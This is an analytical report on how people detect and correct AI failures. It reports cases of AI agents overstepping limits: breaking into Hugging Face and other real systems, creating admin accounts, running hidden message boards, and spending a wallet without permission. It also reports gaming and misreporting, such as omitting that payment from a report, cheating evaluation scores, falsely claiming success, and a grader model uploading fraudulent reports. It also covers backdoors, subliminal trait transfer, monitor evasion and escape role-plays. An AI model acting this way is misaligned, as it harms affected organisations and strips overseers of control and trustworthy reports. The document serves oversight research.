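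Applied to reverting, the argument extends the dependence that Shu and Wei describe from a single company to society as a whole. Competitors have to adopt AI to keep up, so the old skills disappear everywhere, and other institutions adjust to the new speed and cost, all without an obvious moment to object. After some years, people could still switch off any one of these systems, but to go back they would have to rebuild professions and organizations that no longer exist.

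The argument depends on uninterrupted AI progress, an assumption shared by such gradual scenarios, according to the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). If the disruption slowed AI development, or people used their remaining influence to slow it, the process might stop while it was still reversible. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can avoid this outcome by limiting the growth of AI's influence and strengthening their own, but expect this to require international coordination, extensive regulation and new research. Their argument therefore shows that waiting for a clear emergency may be a mistake, but not that reversal must become impractical.

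### What retraining needs

Retraining is the remaining option if every stored version has the fault, or if nobody is willing to give up the new version's abilities. The developer can continue training the faulty model or build a new one from an earlier stage. Continuing is cheaper, but it can leave the fault in place. Gong and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a study in which backdoors (hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger) survived later safety training. The researchers planted the backdoors on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often accidental faults survive.

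Further training can also cause new faults. Even harmless-looking data can weaken safety behavior a model learned earlier, such as refusing dangerous requests. Precise repairs are difficult because the causes of one behavior may be spread across many weights. An analysis of refusal found several interacting internal features that partly duplicated one another. Changing some of these features might leave part of a fault in place or damage something useful.

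If the developer hasn't diagnosed a fault, it may retrain the model using whatever caused the fault. Suppose a grader rewards finished tasks, ignores permission violations, and has to choose between two updates, one that leads to harmful actions in 10% of cases and one that does so in 30%. If the riskier update finishes more tasks, the grader will always choose it. Choosing at random would give an average harm rate of 20%, so the grader adds ten percentage points. Gong and colleagues use the same two rates to measure this effect. Retraining with that grader would favor the same fault again.

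Some graders are much more reliable than others. Chen and colleagues rank them from formal verifiers, programs that can prove an answer correct, down to a model's own assessment of its work. Near the bottom, a model and its grader can confirm each other's mistakes, and models that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judgments. No formal verifier exists for a broad quality such as honesty, so retraining a model to be safer usually relies on weaker graders than retraining it to do better at mathematics.

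Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that companies keep training data, monitoring tools and safety tests independent of the system being tested. If the system has influenced any of them, staff should stop using the affected material, discard every safety conclusion based on it and test the system again with independent material. This could be a lot of work for a company whose AI wrote most of the tests.

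### How successors inherit faults

Data from a faulty model can carry the fault into its successors, and filtering out the visibly bad examples may not prevent this. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes:

1. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait through its instructions, such as an obsession with cats.
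2. The teacher wrote something unrelated, such as continuations of a sequence of numbers. The output never mentioned the trait.
3. They trained a second model, the student, on this output.
4. The student sometimes acquired the trait. Asked for its favorite animal, it might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in a smaller model with public weights, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Google's Gemma 3. But the effect may depend on how developers train the student. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may not appear in a successor whose developers train all of its weights. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service,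 so outsiders can't easily tell whether LoRA explains the effect in GPT-4o.

A model can also influence its successors by filtering their training data. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for training. Its creators had one of Meta's Llama models rate pages for educational value, then used the ratings to train a filter. Models trained on the filtered collection scored better on benchmarks, so developers have a good reason to work this way. But if the rating model undervalued some kinds of pages, the filter might remove them from the next model's training data, even though people wrote all the text.

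Failures can also spread through code and tools. Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for finishing the task and uses the skill again in later work. A new model trained on records of that work may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the saved skill would not then correct the new model.

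Agents can change the standard that reviewers use to recognize a fault. According to Carlucci and colleagues, people and programs gradually come to judge new code against code, tests and documentation that agents wrote. If the agents share a bias, it comes to look normal. An agent that can revise the procedure for approving changes could do more damage, because one weakened check might let through many later faults.

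The evidence for inheritance is still limited. Most of these studies cover one or two rounds of training, and Gong and colleagues say that the failures they collected don't necessarily show risk building up over repeated self-improvement. Successors with the same fault may also have each acquired it from a common source rather than from their predecessors. Researchers could test this by removing the suspected source, preventing any new contact with it and checking whether the fault remains.

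### The odds over many generations

Even a small risk of passing on a fault adds up over many generations of AI systems. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that nobody notices and that all later generations inherit. The probability that no generation has introduced one is 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60 after ten generations and 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36 after twenty. Twenty generations would take ten years if a new one arrived every six months, but less than two years if one arrived every month.

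Additional checks between generations improve these odds. How much they help depends on whether they examine only the latest changes or the whole model.

| Generations | Latest model is clean, no extra check | Check catches half of new faults | Check catches half of all faults, including inherited ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

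Checking the whole model in every generation, instead of only the new changes, gives people more than one chance to catch each fault. Faults therefore don't accumulate, and the probability of a clean model levels off at about 0.95. This assumes that people repair every fault they find before building the next generation.

The 5% figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that every generation has the same chance of a fault, regardless of what happened in the others. Real faults may have a common cause. If all twenty generations rely on one training tool that has a 5% chance of being faulty, and nothing else can go wrong, there is a 95% chance that none of them has the fault and a 5% chance that all of them do.

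Checks may not be independent either. The odds in the last column hold only if a check that misses a fault once might catch it the next time. A grader with a blind spot will miss the same fault every time, so the odds fall back toward those in the first column. A second grader doesn't help if it has the same blind spot, which might happen if both were trained on the same data.

### What a pause stops

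A developer that announces a pause might stop training new models, stop using its models internally or withdraw them from the public, and each of these steps leaves different activities running.

| What the company stops | What it prevents | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training | New generations of the model | Harm from models already in use |
| Internal use | More code, data and tests from the faulty model | Harm to the public, and training by other means |
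| Public use | Further harm to the company's customers | Use of the faulty model to build its successor |

To interrupt an improvement loop, a company must stop training and stop using the faulty model for research. Even then, a public version could continue to harm users. The systems may also keep changing after training stops, because agents that save memories and skills can change their behavior while their weights stay the same. To stop all change, the company would also have to prevent agents from saving new memories and skills.

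Stopping a system abruptly can itself cause damage. Carlucci and colleagues give the example of a stop command that arrives after an agent has deleted something but before it has written the replacement. If an AI system controls part of a power grid and a failure is already spreading, switching off the controller won't bring the power back. People need a fallback for essential work, such as an older model they trust. An unnecessary stop may also make staff less willing to order or obey the next one.

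A pause at one company has no direct effect on its competitors or on copies of a model that other people hold. If the length of tasks that competitors' systems can complete doubles every four months, a company that pauses for a year falls behind by three doublings, or a factor of eight, on that measure. This is a strong reason not to pause alone, and it explains the interest in commitments or laws that would apply to several developers at once.

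It is also hard to know when a pause can safely end. Gong and colleagues call it an open question when a failure has been repaired and when it is merely absent from the current tests. They suggest checking for remaining risk, for effects on anything built from the faulty system, and for signs that the fault returns as the system continues to change. The company can't do that last check during a pause, so it would have to let a limited version of the system start changing again and be ready to stop it.

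## How long detection and repair took in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, during training or testing at several companies, AI agents entered computer systems they had no permission to use. People have since reconstructed when each failure began, when someone noticed it and when the company acted.

| Incident | Date | Discovery | Disclosure | Corrective step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July, inside its main systems from 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI finished shutting down the main model on 29 July |
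| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI knew in August | The government learned of it on 10 September | OpenAI barred internet access when it restarted training on 1 October |
| OpenAI agent spends cryptocurrency without permission | 26 June | OpenAI, in September | Mid-October | OpenAI extended monitoring to all such tests |
| Anthropic models break into real systems during tests | From April | Anthropic knew by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training |
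| OpenAI agent gets internet access during training | 20 September | OpenAI, apparently the same day | 25 September | OpenAI paused training until 1 October |

### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR found that about 700 agents attacked and about 1,200 used an unauthorized message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first known action to 9 July. The agents entered the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July.

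Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI-assisted monitoring with discovering the attack. Hugging Face still didn't know whose model was behind it when it published the disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

On 19 July an alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity on its own network. According to OpenAI's technical report, nothing at first connected this activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Identifying the attacker required records from both companies.

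Counting from 11 July, Hugging Face took two days to contain the attack, and OpenAI took nine to learn of its own part in it. But the failure had started much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An OpenAI team saw both kinds of behavior in late May, so OpenAI noticed the failure within weeks at most, but didn't understand what it meant until 20 July. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating.

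The repair for that earlier problem didn't last. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the message board, and resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Unlike the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update in 2025, this repair left the faulty model running.

OpenAI staff may have missed another chance in June. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), a lawsuit filed by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 16 November alleges that on 27 June a monitoring tool reported agents searching for weaknesses in their test environment, and that OpenAI took this for part of the test and carried on. No court has ruled on the claim yet.

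After OpenAI understood the problem, it moved much faster:

1. In the first hours of 20 July, responders stopped programs the agents had started and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created.
2. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the main model and its close relatives.
3. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
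4. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had only just identified.

If the failure began with the internet access on 26 May, OpenAI took 55 days to understand what was happening and another nine to shut the models down, 64 in total. Relying on a shutdown is risky, because OpenAI missed one version until 29 July even though it was actively searching computers it owned and fully controlled.

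OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack. Under the new procedure described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something. If the alert is among the most serious, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

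An hour is a great improvement on eight weeks, but the agents could still take about 150 actions in that time before anyone stopped them. This estimate is based on their average rate between 9 and 13 July, when they took 17,613 recorded actions, according to Dubach.

### Failures discovered months later

OpenAI took longer to discover some less conspicuous failures. One on 18 June involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the event, or about two-thirds of a four-month doubling time.

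In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) counted 19 incidents on a page that OpenAI set up after the Hugging Face attack. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. In mid-October it added four incidents from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September.

In one of these cases, on 26 June, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September, at least 67 days later. According to Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, the agent left the payment out of its report, but it had asked in its written reasoning whether it had permission. In another case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first rejected its request. This agent had also written down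 doubts about whether this was ethical, and an automated grader still marked some of its answers correct.

The evidence was therefore in OpenAI's records for months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face attack. The August and September discovery dates may partly reflect when OpenAI started looking, rather than how hard the failures were to find. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the search might have started later.

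Outsiders were also first to raise other failures. On 29 July Irregular, a company that tests AI models, told OpenAI that one of its models had broken into a real website, mistaking it for part of a simulated test. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had targeted a German wiki only after the news agency Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees are right, most of the delay in that case came after staff knew about the failure.

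Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, so the earliest had gone undisclosed for three to four months by 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations.

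### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI's first pause after the attack was partial. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the large run's restart to 28 August, 48 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI published the document on 1 September.

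Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent at OpenAI gained limited internet access during a training run. Five days later, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. It resumed this work on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October.

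OpenAI says this pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, while California says it lasted five, according to Infobae. OpenAI's figure is consistent with counting from the day of the incident, and California's with counting from the announcement. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake for 20 September because it doesn't fit OpenAI's count.

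During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. Outsiders can't yet confirm that its defenses are sound. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

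Better security confines a misaligned agent without changing what it tries to do. thezvi made this point in a newsletter about an earlier case, in which OpenAI paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards. thezvi approved of the pause but objected to treating misalignment as a problem only when it interfered with a planned release.

OpenAI also tried to change the models' behavior. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, and added tempting targets that the models were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, went after those targets 56% of the time. The next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. This is the year's best evidence that a repair to behavior carried over into a later model, although GPT-6 Astra might have left the targets alone because it recognized the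 test.

The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted into the next version. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI found the fault before release, early enough to protect the public.

New failures occurred after training restarted. Forlini reports that on 6 October, a model OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings. In November, the release of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was uncertain, but according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had not confirmed any link to the security incidents.

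### How much control people kept

People contained the failures in the table but could not undo all their effects. After the attack, Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. But one OpenAI agent had copied some private data into a public dataset, and deleting that dataset would not remove copies that others might have made.

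None of the systems involved is known to have been able to block its own correction. OpenAI's responders stopped the agents' programs and deleted their accounts, and these measures worked. But the agents had gained access that could have helped them interfere. They had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and could read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios. One of the weaknesses METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

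Correction took from days to months, which was fast enough for these systems. A system better at hiding its actions would have been harder to stop after eight weeks of unrecognized activity.

### What the incident record leaves out

All these times come from failures that somebody noticed and made public. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests and had disclosed only 27 of those cases. If so, the public record covers about a third of the failures OpenAI knew about, and neither number includes failures it missed. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the lawsuit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem, Inc. Russia reports.

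Other counts are hard to compare with these. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), but one failure can affect several organizations. OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) also count near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, as incidents. By that definition, a company that reported only actual harm would leave out many of its incidents.

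Independent investigators could check only part of the Hugging Face timeline. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the signs that staff saw in May and the shutdown that began on 19 July, so the evidence for the slowest and fastest parts of the correction comes mainly from OpenAI.

Another problem is that a list can include recent failures only if someone found them quickly. Suppose ten failures happen every month, and people find five within days and the other five after four months. A list published at the end of October would include all ten from June but only five from each month since. It would look as if failures had halved after June and people had found every later one within days. Most of the incidents on OpenAI's page date from May and June. Its new safeguards may have worked, or it may not yet have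 found many of the later failures.

Records are also likely to miss the agents that are best at hiding what they do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its limits and used some form of deception. People eventually saw through the deception in those cases, so the count doesn't measure how often deception succeeds.

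## Whether AI can speed up oversight as much as development

Oversight need not stay at human speed, because the AI systems that speed up development can also test models, review code and look for fixes. The worked example left this out by assuming that people need seven months to correct a failure, however fast AI improves. AI already helps people notice failures, as it did at Hugging Face in July.

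If AI shortened the correction time by the same factor as the doubling time, people would be as likely as before to finish a correction in time. But any step people still do themselves takes up a growing share of the available time. Suppose development becomes four times as fast, so a safety margin that used to last 12 months lasts three. If AI speeds up noticing, diagnosis and repair by the same factor, so that together they take 1.5 months, and people still take a month to decide, the correction takes 2.5 months and finishes half a month before the margin runs out. At eight times the original speed, the margin lasts 1.5 months and the correction takes 1.75, so it finishes too late.

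### Automated alignment researchers

The best evidence that AI can speed up alignment research comes from two 2026 projects connected with Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer. In the earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. This setup is an analogy for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

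Each method's score is the share of a performance gap that it recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right and learning from correct answers would bring the strong model to 80%, a strong model that reaches 75% scores 0.75, because it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap.

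Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the cost as about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The best method from this experiment also worked on math and coding problems, but another failed on coding. The models were small, and when the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

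The second project is closer to correcting a failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents repair ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking:

1. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours.
2. Each agent proposed a training method, and a monitoring model checked its code for shortcuts such as the use of test data.
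3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety tests.
4. The program rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions.
5. The researchers tried the leading methods on a safety test the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations and on larger models.

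On the unseen test, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of their lead was probably luck.

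In another experiment, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent had used this same audit to choose among its attempts, which probably inflated the score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

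Even so, a 60-hour repair is much faster than the month assumed in the worked example. But it would shorten the seven months by less than one, because the agents need a test that already defines the failure. Agents like these could not have started work on GPT-4o's sycophancy until someone noticed the problem and built a test for it.

### Research without an automatic score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no program can grade. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other concerned how to detect that a model for tables of data is facing data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000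 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, but they gave up good ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when it repeated the other project.

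The agents' own AI reviewer looked more promising. It never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it pointed out many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how accurate the reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two projects are too few to establish what agents can do. The graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

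### Whether capability research gains more

Lermen argues that automation will speed up research on AI capabilities much more than research on alignment, mainly because capabilities are easier to score. A program can check whether code works, so agents can try many changes and keep the ones that help. On one programming benchmark, the best published score rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Lermen considers properties such as honesty, corrigibility and a lack of interest in power much harder to define and score.

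The automated alignment results weaken this premise, since agents improved the scores for both deception and power seeking. Capability scores can also mislead, as METR found when it compared a programming benchmark's results with what maintainers would accept. But corrigibility was not among the ten failures, and there are no tests for failures that haven't been identified.

Another premise is that a model can fake good behavior when it recognizes a safety test, but can't fake the ability to solve a hard problem. The new results do little to address this because most come from small models, with roughly two to seven billion weights, which are probably worse at recognizing tests. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, the researchers rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested, but this did not remove any awareness it already had.

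Alignment researchers also have to answer conceptual questions, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions. Agents did not face these questions in the repair experiments, because people had already chosen the behaviors and the tests. The two rejected papers suggest that agents would struggle with such questions. But capability research may need open-ended thinking too. Some of the 25 AI researchers interviewed for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) thought self-improving AI would require a breakthrough in creativity or in telling true hypotheses from false ones.

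So the main difference is between research that has a reliable score and research that doesn't. Capability research probably has reliable scores more often, and they often come sooner. Chen, Wen and Kirchner could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training, but they expect some harder failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. In 48 hours, an agent could run dozens of half-hour trials but only one two-day trial. Alignment research might therefore keep improving and still fall behind capability research. Nearly all of Field's interviewees expected AI to improve faster than people can evaluate and govern it, though this is a forecast rather than a measurement.

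Lermen's last premise is that automated oversight needs an overseer people can trust, which alignment research has yet to produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overseer could mislead people without meaning to. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones people miss. Today's models already misreport their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases.

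Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine many results into one judgment of whether the next model is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and together provide no more evidence than one, the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 33%. A developer who treated these ten papers as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper was right about its own experiment.

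### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, oversee a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often it succeeds by having language models play four games in which one side acted as overseer and the other tried to defeat the oversight.

They measured the gap between the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, the weaker player wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)), so a 400-point gap gives it about a 9% chance. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then worked out how general ability translated into skill at each game, because a model can be better at catching deception than at deceiving, or the reverse.

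| Game | What the stronger model tries to do | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid exposure as the one secret attacker in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of its side of a question | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a role-play | 9.4% |

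The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. More encouragingly, in every game except Backdoor Code, greater general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. People may therefore be able to choose forms of oversight that favor the overseer.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the target is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability. Engels and colleagues' formula then gives these results:

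| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are much better than one, but eight are worse than four because there are more chances to fail.

The games are too simple to predict how often oversight would fail at an AI company. The researchers also told the models to act as opponents, and people could often spot the hidden code easily. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) later found a similar pattern on a more realistic task, in which monitors read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating on math problems. Larger monitors caught more, but one with 72 billion weights did little better than one with 14 billion, and stronger models were harder to catch. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead proposes a procedure, with formal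 guarantees, that makes agents act more cautiously while they work.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A company could try to make up for an unreliable AI reviewer by adding another. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both. But suppose that 5% of all faults are invisible to both reviewers, and each still misses 10% overall. Each then misses about 5.3% of the remaining faults. If they miss those independently, the share of all faults that gets past both is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%.

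| Reviewers | Faults that all miss, if independent | Faults that all miss, with a shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

No number of such reviewers would bring the share of faults missed below 5%. A person who misses 40% of faults would be a better second reviewer if their misses were independent of the AI's, because together they would miss only 4%. So people can be useful reviewers even when they are slower and less accurate than the AI.

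AI models share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. If they do so on 91%, they show half of the possible agreement beyond chance: (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The paper's measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and the probabilities they assign to them.

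They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, with especially high overlap between models from the same developer. AI judges also favored models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

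The automated alignment experiments had this weakness because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and decided which runs involved cheating. It confirmed 39 cases in 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of these cases led to a method that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported as the best. But the 39 cases would not include any kind of cheating that Opus 4.8 fails to recognize.

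### How to test an AI reviewer

Developers can plant known faults in a body of work and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds all of 300 planted faults, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of faults of that kind. They also have to include sound work, because a reviewer that rejects everything would find every planted fault.

To detect shared blind spots, evaluators need to know which faults each reviewer missed. If two reviewers each miss ten of 100 planted faults, about one fault should escape both if their mistakes are independent. If eight escape both, the second reviewer has caught only two that the first missed. The work under review should also come from models stronger than the reviewer, since a reviewer that catches the faults of an equally capable model may miss those of a stronger one.

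Planted faults include only the kinds that somebody thought of. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using real research projects that finished after a model's training data ended, so the researchers know the results but the model doesn't. They also propose a test in which non-experts use AI to help them judge work that an expert can grade, which imitates people overseeing research they don't fully understand.

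All these tests depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Deploying a much more capable model and waiting is not a safe way to find out whether it is misaligned, so people would have to trust that a reviewer's skill on problems with known answers carries over to this question. Bowkis and colleagues consider predicting when such skill will carry over an open problem.

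## Whether trial and error can work for the first system able to resist correction

None of the systems that failed in 2026 is known to have been able to block its own correction. Developers could learn from each failure and try again. Some researchers argue that this method will break down when a system's safety margin reaches zero and it can resist. Their argument has three premises:

1. Sooner or later, someone will build a system that could block its own correction.
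2. The failures of weaker systems do not reliably show how that system will fail.
3. If that system is misaligned and blocks its correction, people lose the chance to learn from the failure and try again.

They conclude that the system has to be safe on the first attempt. This follows from the first and third premises alone, while the second explains why success would be hard. If weaker systems were a reliable guide, developers could practice on them, much as pilots practice in simulators. Someone who thinks they are a reliable guide can therefore accept that there is only one attempt and still be fairly optimistic about it.

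### From existential risk to the "first critical try"

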